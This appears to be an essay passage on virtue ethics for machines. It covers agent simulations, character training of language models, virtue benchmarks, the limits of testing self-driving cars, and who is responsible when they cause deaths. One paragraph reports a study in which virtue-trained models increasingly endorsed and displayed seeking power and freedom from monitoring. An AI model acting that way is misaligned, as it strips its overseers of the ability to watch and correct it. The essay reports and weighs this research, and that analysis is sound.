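In 2022 Stenseke described simulated agents based on virtue ethics. A hundred of them live on an island and cross bridges each round to look for food, which grows on only one of four outer islands at a time. On each trip an agent has a 10 percent chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent on the same bridge rescues it. Agents can also ask where the food is, and hungry ones can beg. The simulation is a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each individual leave the group worse off.

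Every agent has separate scores for courage, generosity and honesty, each between −1 (too little) and +1 (too much). The current has a random strength on the same scale, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds that strength. After each response, a learning rule checks whether the action served the agent's goal and adjusts the relevant score. The goal represents eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for a flourishing life. In some runs, agents also copy the virtues of more successful agents with the same goal, whom they treat as moral exemplars.

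Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 rounds. The table converts his results into average deaths per round:

| Goal | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 12.3 | – |
| Self-interest | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise from others | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Mix of selfishness and selflessness | 9.2 | 9.0 |

(New agents replace those that die and usually inherit the average virtues of two others, so the population can change even without learning.)

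The mixed goal worked best, and the rescue rule suggests why. If the current has strength s, a rescue succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2, and a failed attempt kills both agents. An attempt therefore leads to an expected

2 × [1 − (1 − s)/2] = 1 + s deaths,

compared with one death if nobody helps. Attempting a rescue is better only when s is below zero. An agent that always ignores a drowning neighbour and an agent that always dives in both average one death per call for help, while an agent with a courage of exactly 0 averages 0.75. Stenseke attributes the disappointing result for praise partly to recklessness, which the other agents praised.

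Aristotle would recognise a mean between cowardice and recklessness here, but a utilitarian who added up expected deaths would choose the same point. The experiment therefore does not show that virtue accounts for anything the utilitarian calculation omits. Stenseke denies that his agents are consequentialists in disguise, because outcomes guide only their learning, while their character produces their actions. This fairly describes how the agents decide, but he still compared them by the number of deaths, which he admits is a crude utilitarian measure.

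The agents also fall well short of virtue as Aristotle understood it. He required a virtuous person to know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a firm character. The agents have at most a stable disposition. Each of their virtues responds to a single kind of request, so courage never conflicts with honesty, yet handling such conflicts is central to McDowell's account. The selfish agents also learned by the same method as the others. "Trained disposition" would be a more accurate name than "virtue". The name makes no difference to a drowning agent, but understanding matters when a situation differs from those in training.

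### Training language models for character

Developers of large language models have started to train deliberately for character. According to *Open Character Training* (2025), leading companies use such training to encourage traits like curiosity and thoughtfulness, but have not disclosed all the details. Academic researchers had no established way to carry out this training or test the results.

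Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, note that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude aims to make it a good, wise and virtuous agent. They tested a related approach, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers to fit written principles and the rewritten answers become training examples. One set described a virtuous agent that pursues excellence and values its autonomy and dignity. Another, based on Aristotle's account of natural slaves, described an agent whose goals humans set. A third, general set aimed at helpful and harmless behaviour.

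The virtuous models did especially well at avoiding ordinary harms, such as helping with weapons or harassment. But with more training they increasingly endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking power or freedom from monitoring. The subordinate models endorsed and displayed such behaviour least, but were the most likely to comply with ordinary harmful requests.

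The result depends on how the researchers described virtue. Principles that put more weight on modesty and less on independence might have produced a different character. The trade-off between independence and obedience would still matter for machines in emergencies. A vehicle that tends to keep to its own decisions might resist a correct order to stop, while a completely obedient one might follow a malicious order.

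*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether character carries over to unfamiliar cases. The researchers trained versions of a small model on consequentialist, duty-based, virtue-based or subordinate principles. Some versions received safety examples about only one kind of harm, such as harassment, but became safer on other kinds too. The principles that worked best with broad training were not always those that carried over best from narrow training. This suggests that developers should test a moral approach on situations they left out of training. However, a model's answers to written requests are weak evidence about how a vehicle would behave.

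Researchers have also tried to measure character directly. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) compares a model's ranking of five responses to a dilemma with a ranking from most to least expressive of a virtue such as courage. Each ranking gives 5 points to its first response, 4 to its second, and so on down to 1. The test multiplies the two point values for each response and adds the products, so perfect agreement scores 55 and exactly opposite rankings score 35. A model that swaps only the top two responses scores 54, even if the response it puts first would be a disastrous choice in practice.

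*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that good behaviour alone does not show that a system has learned the values behind it, and reports direct evidence that a system can have one without the other. It interprets Aristotle's practical wisdom as including both working out what a situation calls for and acting on the answer. Uber's software failed to work out what the situation called for in Tempe, because it never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian crossing the road.

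### What to program and how to check it

Many critics complain that virtue ethics gives engineers nothing to program. Hursthouse defines right action as what a virtuous person would do, which seems unhelpful to engineers who do not know what a virtuous driver would do. She replied that each virtue gives an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and each vice a prohibition. People already know a lot about reckless and inconsiderate driving, such as following too closely. In 2016 Sarah Thornton and colleagues applied a related idea to vehicle control by making the weights of costs and rules depend on a vehicle's role. An ambulance with a dying patient might then pass a red light that a taxi must obey.

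Asking what a virtuous person would do helps most before an emergency begins. Robert Johnson objected in *Virtue and Right* (2003) that people sometimes ought to do things a virtuous person would never need to do, because she would not have got into their position. A considerate driver would not have come up too fast behind a cyclist, so asking what she would do now does little to decide between braking, swerving and hitting a barrier. Hursthouse accepts that in some dilemmas two virtuous people may choose differently and both act well. That is plausible for two drivers, but a company still needs one policy for its whole fleet, and utilitarian aggregation can provide it.

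Learned dispositions are also hard to inspect. An engineer can read a harm formula, but a network may contain billions of numbers whose individual meaning is unclear. Defenders reply that countries license human drivers after a short test, even though nobody can read their character either. But an examiner can assume that a candidate sees most dangers much as other people do. A network may have learned a different pattern that gives the right answers in every test but could give wrong ones in situations the tests didn't cover.

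If a network handles n independent emergencies without a mistake, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000, they need about 30,000 faultless tests that resemble the emergencies it will face. They can also alter the network's internal states and observe the effects, which is hardly possible with a human driver. *Functional Emotion Without Character* reports that such interventions provide strong evidence that emotion-like states in language models influence their behaviour. For a vehicle, it may be safer still to let the network propose manoeuvres and have a simpler program block dangerous ones, as the shield does in Dargasz's design.

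### Who answers for the machine?

If engineers cannot predict what a trained machine will do, it may be unfair to blame them for it. In a 2004 paper, Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently know about and control. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can follow rules that its manufacturer did not write and cannot predict, and its operator may have no more control over it. In that case, nobody can justly be held responsible.

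Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, one of these weapons deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make choices they did not foresee, and the commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

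The usual reply is that designers answer for the policy they chose, even if they could not predict a particular act. Suppose tests show that a braking network makes a serious mistake in one emergency in 10,000, and a company's fleet faces a million emergencies a year. The company can expect about 100 serious mistakes a year, though it cannot predict which emergencies will produce them. It decided how to train the network, how long to test it and whether to put it on the road, so it can be asked to justify those decisions. This reply is weaker if the company could not reasonably have discovered the risk, although it still chose to release a machine with unknown risks.

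The Tempe crash shows how hard it is to assign responsibility when many people made the decisions that led to a crash. Uber had chosen to delay hard braking and to keep Volvo's emergency brake off, so it could have foreseen the danger. Yet prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company, while the operator in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for the failure of a system they only partly control.

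A written sum can make some of those decisions easier to trace. In the cyclist example, a small change in the weights sent the car into the barrier. The company can record who chose those weights and why. With a trained disposition, the corresponding choices are implicit in the examples, the rewards and the decision to stop testing. Records of these choices can explain why the company trusted the network but may not explain why the car hit a particular person.

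A company's car may kill somebody even if the company chose the best available policy and tested it carefully. The company would then deserve no more blame than Williams's lorry driver. But like him, it would still have caused the death, and it should give the family compensation and an honest account of what happened. Cruise failed to give even the regulator such an account after the San Francisco crash.
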